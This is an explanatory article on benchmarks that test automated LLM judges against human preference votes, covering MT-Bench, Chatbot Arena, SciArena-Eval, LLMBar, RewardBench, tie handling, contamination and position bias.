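# Benchmarks for automated judges: how often a model picks the answer people prefer

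## Automated judges and the first tests against human votes

An automated judge is a model that assesses other models' answers. To find out whether a new chatbot beats the old one, a developer can show the judge a question and an answer from each, ask which answer is better, and repeat this over a few hundred questions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way of evaluating language models. Developers also use the judges' verdicts as a training signal.

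These verdicts are useful to the extent that they match the ones people would give. A judge benchmark, also called a meta-evaluation benchmark, tests this with a set of answers whose verdicts are already known, usually from people. A judge's accuracy is the share of items on which its choice matches the recorded one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the current form of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

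### Answers without an answer key

Many tests of language models don't need a judge. A multiple-choice question has one right letter and a programming exercise comes with test cases, so a short script can mark thousands of answers. But one question in the test set of Zheng and colleagues asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which a script can't mark because two excellent posts might not share a single sentence.

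Researchers long relied on overlap metrics such as BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that such metrics are fast and consistent but measure only surface similarity, and work poorly for stories and instructions. They also become less reliable as models improve. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with the choices of hired labelers. On pairs of summaries from an ordinary model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the labelers' choice about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

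People can judge such answers, but this takes time and money. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training data of Stiennon and colleagues. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to check the facts in each answer before choosing, which took three to five minutes per pair. Zheng and colleagues paid their labelers $20 per 20 questions, or roughly $35 an hour. Six models form 15 pairs, so at that rate one vote on every pair for each of 80 questions costs $1,200. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, which raises the cost to $98,000. Each new version of a model requires new votes.

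### Reward models and prompted judges

The older kind of automated judge is the reward model, which is trained on preference data to give preferred answers higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding an output to a language model that produces a single score. They trained it on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, where a labeler had picked the better of the two, then tested it on summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained to judge. The larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, picked the summary labelers preferred 66.5% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. It later became standard to compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

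A prompted judge is a general language model that is told in words to compare or score answers, with no training specific to judging. Zheng and colleagues instructed the model to be impartial, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to explain itself briefly, and to end with one of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. This format is called pairwise comparison. They had two reasons to expect it to work. Chat models such as GPT-4 had already been trained on human preferences, so their choices might resemble human ones, and the written explanation lets a person see the reasons given for a verdict.

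One question in their study asks for four headlines for an article about a discovery in renewable bio-energy. The headlines should be catchy and scientifically accurate, and should treat the ethical dilemmas of bio-energy with care. Answer A includes a headline that begins "The Ethics of Bio-Energy". Answer B offers "Renewable Bio-Energy to Power Cities for the Next 100 Years" and similar headlines. GPT-4 chose A because, it said, B ignored the ethical part of the request. The labeler who voted on the same pair did not choose A. On a judge benchmark, this item counts against GPT-4, though many readers would probably agree with its choice.

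Zheng and colleagues showed labelers GPT-4's explanation whenever its judgment disagreed with their vote. The labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence for GPT-4's judgments, because the labelers saw an argument for only one side, and a fluent argument can persuade people whether or not it is right.

### Votes, arenas and the Bradley–Terry model

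A vote here means one person's choice between two answers to the same question. Researchers can pay for votes, as in the study just described, or collect them for free through an arena, a website where people put questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models chosen by the platform reply side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie, or to reject both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name cannot sway it.

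Chiang and colleagues report that by January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Visitors bring their own questions, so the collection covers what people who like trying out chatbots want from them, in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues warn that the users are largely hobbyists and researchers, and that their prompts may differ from those in professional or specialised use.

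Each vote concerns only two models, whereas a leaderboard has to place dozens. Chatbot Arena gets from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise votes into one strength score per model. If models $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$, the probability that a voter prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 votes against model B. Only the difference between strengths matters, so we can set B's strength to 0. The formula then gives 0.75 when A's strength is $\ln(75/25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the votes had split evenly, A's strength would also be 0.

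With two models, the formula only restates the vote count, but with a third it can predict the result of a comparison nobody has made. If model C wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its strength is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in two votes out of three. For a whole leaderboard, a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Reward models learn by the same formula, using the numbers they give to two answers in place of the strengths of two models.

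### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues tested judges on two collections of votes. For the first, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For instance, the follow-up to writing a post about Hawaii is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. 58 people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. The researchers called these labelers experts because they were more skilled than the average crowd worker.

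The second collection was a random sample of 3,000 of the first 30,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. The sampled votes came from 2,114 IP addresses, and the voters wrote their own questions.

GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, because the order alone could change its verdict. If it picked the same answer both times, the researchers counted that as its choice. Otherwise they recorded a tie. They defined agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among people, the two judges were two different people.

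| Collection of votes | GPT-4 and people, ties left out | Two people, ties left out | GPT-4 and people, ties included | Two people, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question | 85% | 81% | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | 85% | 82% | 66% | 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | 87% | none | 64% | none |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The arena rows lack a human figure because only the visitor who asked a question votes on its answers.

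The main result is the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people at the top left, compared with 81% between two people. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person, since a judge that tends to side with the majority will match single voters more often than they match one another. With ties included, both figures drop by nearly 20 points, and GPT-4 falls a point below the human level on the follow-up questions. Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons, with 859 of 1,343 remaining for GPT-4 and people on the first question. It also makes weaker judges look better. On the arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude reached 83% and 84% without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%, but only 54% and 53% with ties, because they gave fewer firm verdicts.

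The figures for human agreement rest on fewer cases than the size of the study suggests. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that the released MT-Bench data contain about 2,400 comparisons, each with zero to five human votes. Only 761 have the two or more votes needed to show whether people agree.

Agreement also depended heavily on which models had written the answers. Zheng and colleagues sorted the non-tied votes by pair of models and plotted agreement against the difference in the two models' win rates. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were close and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. The 85% is therefore an average over easy and hard pairs, and MT-Bench had many easy ones. LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, was in five of the 15 possible pairs and won about 2% of its coding comparisons and 15% of its writing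 comparisons. GPT-4 would have scored lower if all the models had been closely matched, as they usually are when a developer compares two good systems.

A year later, Chiang and colleagues, from the same circle of researchers, ran a second test. They sampled arena contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, and had two graduate students label them after checking facts. In the contests against Llama-2-13B, the students agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, while GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 81.0% and 78.5% of the time. In the contests against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the students agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 76.3% and 79.3% of the time. These results roughly support the original finding, since GPT-4 came close to the human level in the GPT-3.5-Turbo contests but fell about ten points short in the Llama-2-13B contests, where the students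 agreed more often.

### How one figure became the standard justification

The abstract of the 2023 study reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". Researchers now routinely cite that phrase, or the numbers behind it, to justify using a model as a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI coach for dental hygiene, cites the 80% in its introduction to automated judging, along with a list of judges' known weaknesses. *MindTailor* (2026), on emotional support, compares its own judges with the human figures of 63% and 81%.

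*SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) tests models on questions from Southeast Asia, with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 64.9% of the time with ties included and 91.3% without them. The paper uses the human agreement on MT-Bench, averaged over both turns, as a pass mark and concludes that its findings are reliable. But how often people agree depends on the questions, the answers and the people. The MT-Bench figures come from American graduate students judging six chatbots from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much agreement a judge should reach on other material.

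Later work has also exaggerated the claim. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) credits the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues with showing that GPT-4 matches the human consensus more closely than an individual person does. The study's tables show the opposite. On the first MT-Bench question, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched the majority of voters 85% of the time, while a single labeler matched it 90% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 67% and 81%.

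Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that automated judges have been adopted faster than they have been scrutinised. They say people usually defend the judges by appealing to convergent validity, the idea that a new measure is sound if it correlates with an accepted one. That works only if the accepted measure is sound, and they point to two decades of research in which evaluators defined their criteria differently or not at all. Agreement with badly collected votes is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound. The objection applies less to the 2023 study, which gave labelers much the same instructions as it gave GPT-4, than to the many later studies that cite it for other tasks.

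The figure may not hold for stronger models, other voters or other answers. Norman and colleagues tested stronger models directly by running 21 judges, the newest from March 2026, on the same MT-Bench votes. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with the votes between 79% and 85% of the time, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.8% and GPT-5.4 at 83.6%. None beat the 85% that GPT-4 had scored three years earlier. The limit seems to lie in the votes rather than in the judges' ability, because the same 21 judges ranged from about 65% to 96% on JudgeBench, a set of items where one answer is objectively correct, and the newest models scored highest.

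Results vary more when the voters and the type of answer change. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a platform where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on long answers with citations. They then made a benchmark for judges from 2,000 of the votes. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pairs, they agreed with the original voter 82% of the time, similar to the agreement between people on MT-Bench. The best judge tested, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time.

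## How human votes become test items

SciArena-Eval contains 2,000 questions about scientific literature, each with two answers and a record of which one a researcher preferred. The model o3 matched 65.1% of these votes. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, New York University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), took the items from votes on their own arena, SciArena. The meaning of a judge's score depends on how they produced the answers, recruited the voters and selected the votes.

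### From a question to two answers

A researcher types a question, such as "How do locally described freeform surfaces impact optical system design flexibility?" After a filter checks it for harmful content, a language model turns it into queries for Semantic Scholar, a database with over 100 million abstracts and the full text of 11.7 million papers. The search returns up to 40 passages from full texts and 20 abstracts. A ranking model sorts them by relevance, and the top 30 go to the two models that will answer the question. Both are instructed to cite only those 30.

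SciArena gives both models the same passages, so the votes compare how well they select from sources and write about them, not how well they search. If the search misses an important paper, neither answer will include it. Many people who use AI for literature work use products that do their own searching, but SciArena left out research agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research. In its launch post, Ai2 acknowledged that the search index and prompts can strongly influence answer quality.

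SciArena picks the two models at random from a pool that held 23 models in June 2025. This prevents anyone from choosing contests that favour a particular model, and it mixes very easy comparisons with very close ones. On the leaderboard of January 2026, o3 had 1,151 points and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had 830. These are Elo scores, which are Bradley–Terry strengths rescaled so that a lead of 400 points normally means odds of ten to one. o3's lead of about 320 points implies that voters prefer its answer roughly 86% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were three points apart, which implies an almost even split. A judge that always chose the stronger model would match about 86% of the votes in the first contest and about half in the second. As on MT-Bench, a judge's accuracy therefore depends on which models were in the pool.

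Before the researcher sees the answers, SciArena removes their formatting. It prompts the models for plain text, and GPT-4.1 then removes any remaining bold type or bullet points and moves citations to the ends of sentences. (GPT-4o did this until April 20, 2025.) Zhao and colleagues removed formatting because earlier studies had found that it sways voters, and because such formatting is unusual in scientific writing. However, most chatbot users do see formatted answers, and headings can make a long answer easier to use. SciArena-Eval also can't penalize a judge for favoring bullet points, since no answer has any. GPT-4.1 was also one of the competing models, so it edited both its own answers and those of its competitors, although its instructions allowed only minimal changes.

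### The voters

As on Chatbot Arena, the researcher votes for A, B, a tie or "both bad" before seeing the models' names, though a regular user might still recognise a model's style.

The votes in the first release came from 102 researchers, all of them graduate students. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and some experience with AI literature tools, and completed an hour of training. Of the 102, 42 worked in engineering, 28 in natural science, 16 in healthcare, and 16 in the humanities and social sciences. The screening guards against careless or uninformed votes, but the votes reflect what junior researchers want from a literature summary, which might differ from what a senior scientist wants.

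Voters on an arena also know what they meant by their questions, which a judge has to infer. One SciArena question was "What is the difference between LCOE and LCOA?" LCOE is the levelized cost of electricity, a standard measure in energy economics. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took LCOA to be the levelized cost of ammonia, and explained it with sources. Zhao and colleagues list this among the models' failures, because LCOA here meant the levelized cost of abatement, the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. The question's wording doesn't show which meaning was intended, so a judge could reasonably make the mistake of accepting the ammonia answer.

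### What the judge sees

The prompt for judges, also in the appendix, describes the model as an expert in synthesising scientific literature and instructs it to assess both answers for "relevance, accuracy, clarity, and appropriate use of citations" and choose the better one. The question and the two answers follow. The prompt does not include the 30 passages, so the judge has to assess the use of citations without seeing what the cited papers contain.

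In one failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, a researcher asked whether scientists in a crisis such as the pandemic tend to expand existing partnerships or form new ones. Llama 4 Scout replied that they expand existing ones and cited a 2023 study, but that study was about how American emergency managers worked together when hurricanes struck during the pandemic, not about scientific collaboration. A voter could find this out by opening the paper, while a judge without access to it would need to know the study already or have some other reason to doubt the citation.

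Missing evidence, rather than poor judgment, may therefore explain some of the gap between judges and voters. Zhao and colleagues report no test in which a judge had the passages, so the size of this effect is unknown. Voters may not have opened many papers either.

### From 13,204 votes to 2,000 items

The first release, in July 2025, had 13,204 votes: 6,041 for A, 6,242 for B, 734 ties and 187 for "both bad". Zhao and colleagues randomly drew 500 votes from each of the four disciplines, 250 for A and 250 for B.

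Taking 500 votes per discipline keeps engineering, which has two-fifths of the voters, from dominating the benchmark, but it gives more weight to each voter in a small discipline. The 500 healthcare items come from at most 16 people, or about 31 items each, versus about 12 per engineer. If one healthcare student has unusual tastes, the healthcare score will partly measure how well a judge's choices match those tastes.

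Because the items are balanced between A and B, a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. Balancing made little difference on SciArena, where 49% of the votes for one answer or the other already went to A. It would matter more for *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments on answers in seven languages. On four of its five criteria, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of the cases that were not ties, so without balancing, a judge could score well above 50% by always choosing A.

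Zhao and colleagues left out ties because a tie doesn't show which answer is better. The leaderboard keeps them, counting each as half a win for both models. Voters found the tied pairs hardest to separate, so removing them makes the benchmark easier than the full set of comparisons. It also prevents the benchmark from testing whether a judge recognises a tie. The benchmark also omits "both bad" votes, although a developer would want a judge to notice when both answers have failed.

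In the first release, ties and "both bad" made up 7% of the votes, far below the third of comparisons that MT-Bench loses when ties are excluded. In a later version of the paper, which includes votes up to January 2026, the share was 11% (1,746 ties and 587 "both bad" votes out of 20,832). If that total includes the earlier votes, ties and "both bad" made up nearly a fifth of the votes added since the first release. Perhaps the newer models were harder to tell apart, or the newer voters were less decisive. Either way, a benchmark drawn from the later votes would have to discard a larger share of them.

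The effect of removing ties also depends on what people are voting about. Mikhailov and colleagues asked annotators to compare answers on several criteria and kept the ties. Ties made up 13.8% of judgments on overall quality, 72.4% on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety, so removing them from a safety benchmark would discard about 19 of every 20 items. The share also varied by language. Annotators called 2.0% of the Hindi pairs and 33.5% of the Urdu pairs a tie on overall quality, although the questions were translations of the same 20. The answers also differed between languages, but a gap this large suggests that some annotators call ties more readily than others, which makes a tie an imperfect sign of a hard comparison.

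### Votes from crowds, experts and majorities

A benchmark scores the judge against labels, which are recorded verdicts. In SciArena-Eval, each label is one trained person's vote. When SciArena opened to the public, it began to collect votes from strangers, as Chatbot Arena does. Some of these votes come from careless users or from people trying to raise a model's ranking.

SciArena looks for these users with a method borrowed from Chatbot Arena. It compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates a value $p_i$, which is small when few earlier votes were like it. It then combines the values from a user's first $j$ votes:

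$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

A long run of unusual votes makes $M_j$ large. The site checks $M_j$ at five random points within a user's first 100 votes and flags the user if the value is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The random timing makes the check harder to evade. A knowledgeable user who regularly disagrees with the crowd could also be flagged.

Three of the SciArena researchers reviewed a sample of 150 public votes. They knew too little about the subject to assess 17 of them. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. This test was lenient because they judged whether each vote was acceptable instead of casting their own.

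Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) thought that comparing literature reviews required more control than an open arena provides. For *LitReview Arena*, they recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics through a questionnaire about their research. The topics came from AI survey papers with more than 50 citations. For each pair of reviews, the experts voted separately on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness, and explained their choices in writing. The researchers warned them in the instructions not to be impressed by fluent prose or a large number of citations.

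This gives more informative labels than a single vote, but the setting is less realistic. The experts judged reviews of AI topics that someone else had picked, and they were given instructions describing a good review. Their votes probably resemble peer review more than the choice of a researcher who needs an answer. Some of the competing drafts were also written by people, and these won 77% of their decisive contests against AI systems, so many of the pairs were fairly one-sided.

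When several experts judged the same pair, Zhao, Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict, which is steadier than one person's vote because individual quirks partly cancel out. But a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so a judge that sides with the minority is penalized as much as one that disagrees with every expert. Unlike SciArena-Eval, the benchmark keeps "tie" and "both bad" as possible labels.

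Careful labels are expensive. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators earned $25 an hour and spent an average of 12 minutes on each comparison, so each comparison cost about $5 in pay. They gave a preference and a written reason for each of five criteria. In about 10% of the comparisons, they preferred different answers on different criteria, a conflict that a single overall vote would not have recorded.

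### Pairs in which one answer is known to be worse

Researchers can also get labels by constructing pairs in which one answer has a definite fault. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued that many human votes reflect personal taste, such as a preference for longer answers, and so can't show whether a judge notices objective errors. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

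Of the benchmark's 419 pairs, 100 come from existing preference data, after any pair without an objectively better answer was discarded or rewritten. The other 319 were designed to mislead a judge. In the largest group of these, each instruction was matched with a similar one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. If the original instruction asks for a list of arguments against school uniforms, a polished essay on their history is the wrong answer, even if it is better written.

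They then ran each candidate pair past four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and threw out the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct, so that the remaining pairs would be hard. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, partly because the researchers had removed the pairs that such judges mostly got right. This kind of filtering makes it hard to compare the model that did the filtering with other models.

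Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the LLMBar pairs. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of the pairs when ties were excluded, and on 63% when ties were included, for which chance level is 33%. Zeng and colleagues overstate the difference between the benchmarks by comparing the 94% with the 63% and giving chance level as 50%.

*RewardBench* (2024) applied a similar approach to reward models. Its developers assembled its 2,985 pairs partly automatically and mostly without human votes, and checked them by hand. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

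The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 come from several sources. For one group of questions, the researchers added a precise demand such as "Answer without the letter u", and a short program checks whether an answer complies. For factual questions, they asked some models to include subtle errors, then had two language models independently label every answer as accurate or inaccurate, and kept only the labels on which both agreed. This protects against a single model's mistakes, but, like dropping ties, it probably removes the hardest answers to judge. If both models miss an error, the answer enters the benchmark as correct unless a spot check finds the error.

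Malik and colleagues also found a way to keep ties. Some of their questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many equally good answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and score right answers like "red" and "green" about the same. Part of its mark therefore depends on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of its scores for the right ones.

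Constructed pairs can show that a judge misses errors it should catch. They are less useful for testing whether the judge can predict which of two competent literature summaries a researcher would prefer, since both summaries may be free of definite mistakes.

### Labels written by other models

Human labels are especially expensive for long answers, so some researchers have a model write the labels instead. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, did this for writing, conversation and questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o drew up weighted criteria for each question and scored the answers. The researchers then picked one preferred answer and three that had scored lower. They kept the item only if Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the preferred answer clearly better than each of the other three. For mathematical reasoning, they used a sounder method, checking whether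 the solution was correct.

This procedure is circular because the benchmark tests whether a judge agrees with other judges. A better judge would lose points for correctly identifying a flaw that GPT-4o and Gemini had both missed.

GPT-4o did badly on labels it had helped to create. On every item that survived, it had scored the preferred answer above the other three. But when Huang and colleagues later showed it all four answers together and asked for the best, it chose the preferred one on only 56.9% of the writing items and 46.5% of the question-answering items, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and it had written criteria to follow during the labelling. Even so, the result suggests that the labels depend heavily on how the model is asked. Relatives of the labelling models had no obvious advantage either, since Anthropic's Claude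 Opus 4 scored 79.4% on writing and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.2%.

The preferred answers also differ from the others in ways that have little to do with quality. In the writing items, they average 2,779 tokens (the word pieces in which models process text), against 2,090 for the rejected answers. Most come from large commercial models, while the rejected ones come mainly from smaller models. Huang and colleagues reply that detail is a merit in a long answer, which is fair. But a judge that simply favored longer answers would probably do well here too, so a high score doesn't show whether a judge is rewarding detail or length.

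### How test items age

The answers in a benchmark stay the same while models improve. A judge that could spot the faults of a 2023 chatbot may miss the subtler faults of newer ones, and a benchmark made of old answers won't show this. Even a new benchmark can contain old answers. PRIMEAPE dates from 2026, but its English comparisons largely reuse published answers from models such as GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, which were several generations old by then.

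An arena could supply fresh items as long as people keep voting, but Ai2 closed the SciArena site on July 15, 2026, about a year after its public launch. The paper, code and votes are still available, though researchers can't use the site to collect votes on newer models. The project's published totals differ, partly because they date from different times. The version in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS falls between the first release and the later version.

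| Record | Votes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First release of the paper, July 2025 | 13,204 | 23 |
| NeurIPS 2025 proceedings | over 19,000 | 44 |
| Later version, with data up to January 11, 2026 | 20,832 | 47 |
| Ai2's closing note, July 2026 | 3,919 | not given |

The closing note has the latest date but by far the smallest vote total, from 1,693 users. It may count only the public's votes, not the trained researchers', but Ai2 doesn't explain the difference. The total reported in the papers rose by 7,628 between the first release and January 2026, which is more than public votes alone could account for. The 2,000 items in SciArena-Eval date from the first release, so their answers come from models available by June 2025.

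Published items can also end up in the training data of later models. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this dataset contamination and says it happens most often when developers collect training data from the web. Developers usually check for it by searching for runs of words, for example eight in a row, that appear in both the training data and the test. This misses close copies, such as a mathematics problem with new numbers.

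*Skywork-Reward* (2024), which presents a family of reward models, reports such an overlap in its training data. The RewardBench team told the developers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might also be in RewardBench. The developers looked for shared runs of more than seven words and found 5,402 training prompts that matched 673 prompts in the benchmark. Preference 700K, a larger public collection, had 15,349 that matched 800. When the developers removed most of the overlapping prompts and retrained their models, the scores went up, so contamination had apparently not inflated the earlier scores, possibly because the two sets shared questions, while the score depends on choosing between particular answers.

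Zhao and colleagues published all their votes, and the 2,000 test items in SciArena-Eval are a sample of them. Anyone who trains a reward model on the published votes has to remove the test items first, or the model will have been trained on both the answers and the verdicts.

Malik and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by using previously unreleased questions for about 70% of RewardBench 2. They also checked their prompts against 20 widely used tests and found no overlap. These precautions worked only until the benchmark's publication. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter and uses only benchmarks that came out at most a month before the base model on which its reward model was built. By that rule, SciArena-Eval would be suitable only for base models released before August 2025.

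## How the judge is asked and how its verdict is read

To test a judge on an item, researchers put the question and answers into a prompt, collect the text or number the judge returns, and convert it into a verdict they can compare with the recorded one. They can do each step in many ways, and their choices can change the same judge's score by ten points or more.

### Choosing, scoring and ranking

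*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines six sets of long answers with expert verdicts into a benchmark called LongJudgeBench. Each item gives the judge the original question, the answers, and the form its verdict should take. It may also include a rubric or a reference. The judge replies with a verdict and often an explanation.

SciArena-Eval uses pairwise comparison. A judge can also do pointwise scoring, where it sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, or listwise ranking, where it puts several answers in order.

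Human verdicts are usually preferences, so researchers have to convert the judge's scores and ranks into preferences as well. Chen and colleagues treat the answer with the higher score or better rank as the judge's choice. One of their tasks has four surveys of the same scientific topic, and a single ranking of the four gives a verdict on all six pairs. A ranking also rules out circular verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the judge has to read all four surveys at once, and they average nearly 29,000 tokens each, or about 115,000 in total.

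Pointwise scoring takes less computation when there are many answers, because the number of scores grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. Its weakness is that it can produce ties, as when a judge gives both answers 8 out of 10. Chen and colleagues count a tie as an error if people had a preference, while Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give it half a point. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave equal scores on 35% of RewardBench pairs, so the choice of rule changes its accuracy by more than 17 percentage points.

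The best format depends on the judge. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench when it compared answers than when it scored them separately (90.5% against 88.0%), but Llama-3.1-8B did much worse (68.6% against 79.3%). Wang and colleagues suggest that only a capable model can benefit from seeing both answers together.

Pairwise comparison can also make a judge's preference look stronger than it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare closely matched answers and also score each answer separately. The two answers' average scores typically differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges usually named a winner in the comparisons.

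### From two numbers to a probability

The Bradley–Terry formula, a form of the logistic function, turns a reward model's two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The scores have no fixed range, and adding ten to both would not change the probability.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software package for running judges, apply the same formula to prompted judges, with one addition. Their judge gives the two answers scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ from 0 to 10, and they multiply the difference by a factor $\beta$:

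$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s_A - s_B)}}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.3, which makes the probability respond less sharply to the difference in scores than it would at 1, the usual value for a reward model. Scores of 8 and 6 then give A a 65% chance, compared with 88% when $\beta$ is 1. Equal scores give 50%.

The value of $\beta$ does not affect the accuracy of a single verdict, because any probability above one half counts as a choice of A. It matters when researchers average several probabilities or check whether answers given a 75% chance of winning win three votes in four.

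### Position bias

A judge that compares answers can favor one for its place in the prompt, a bias that scoring each answer separately avoids. Running each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4, tests for this bias. If a judge picks whichever story comes first in both orders, it is choosing by position rather than by the story itself.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on 263 pairs of creative writing and on 90 comparisons of machine-written medical reviews, which experts had judged for insight. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge picked the same position both times.

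| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that guessed at random would pick the same position in both orders on half the pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 78.7% is far above that, so position must have influenced its choices. Rates near or below 50% are harder to interpret, because the two orders are separate runs and a judge may change its verdict by chance. Qwen3-Max did worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B on both tasks, so a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent.

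Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order helps to separate chance from the effect of position. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compares videos edited by people and by AI, tested both repeated and swapped orders. With the order fixed, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with its earlier verdicts 83% to 87% of the time, but the human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. The effect is common across judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chatbot answers, swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge.

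The direction of the bias varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary in that paper, but Yagubyan found that it leaned towards the first answer. In Yagubyan's test, answer "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. That result is less certain, because the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have been favoring its own work.

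Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that a single model's position bias reversed direction between tasks. They asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two school texts was easier to understand, and in another test had it compare student essays. When its verdicts conflicted, it favored the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts and 3% on the essays. A correction developed for one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

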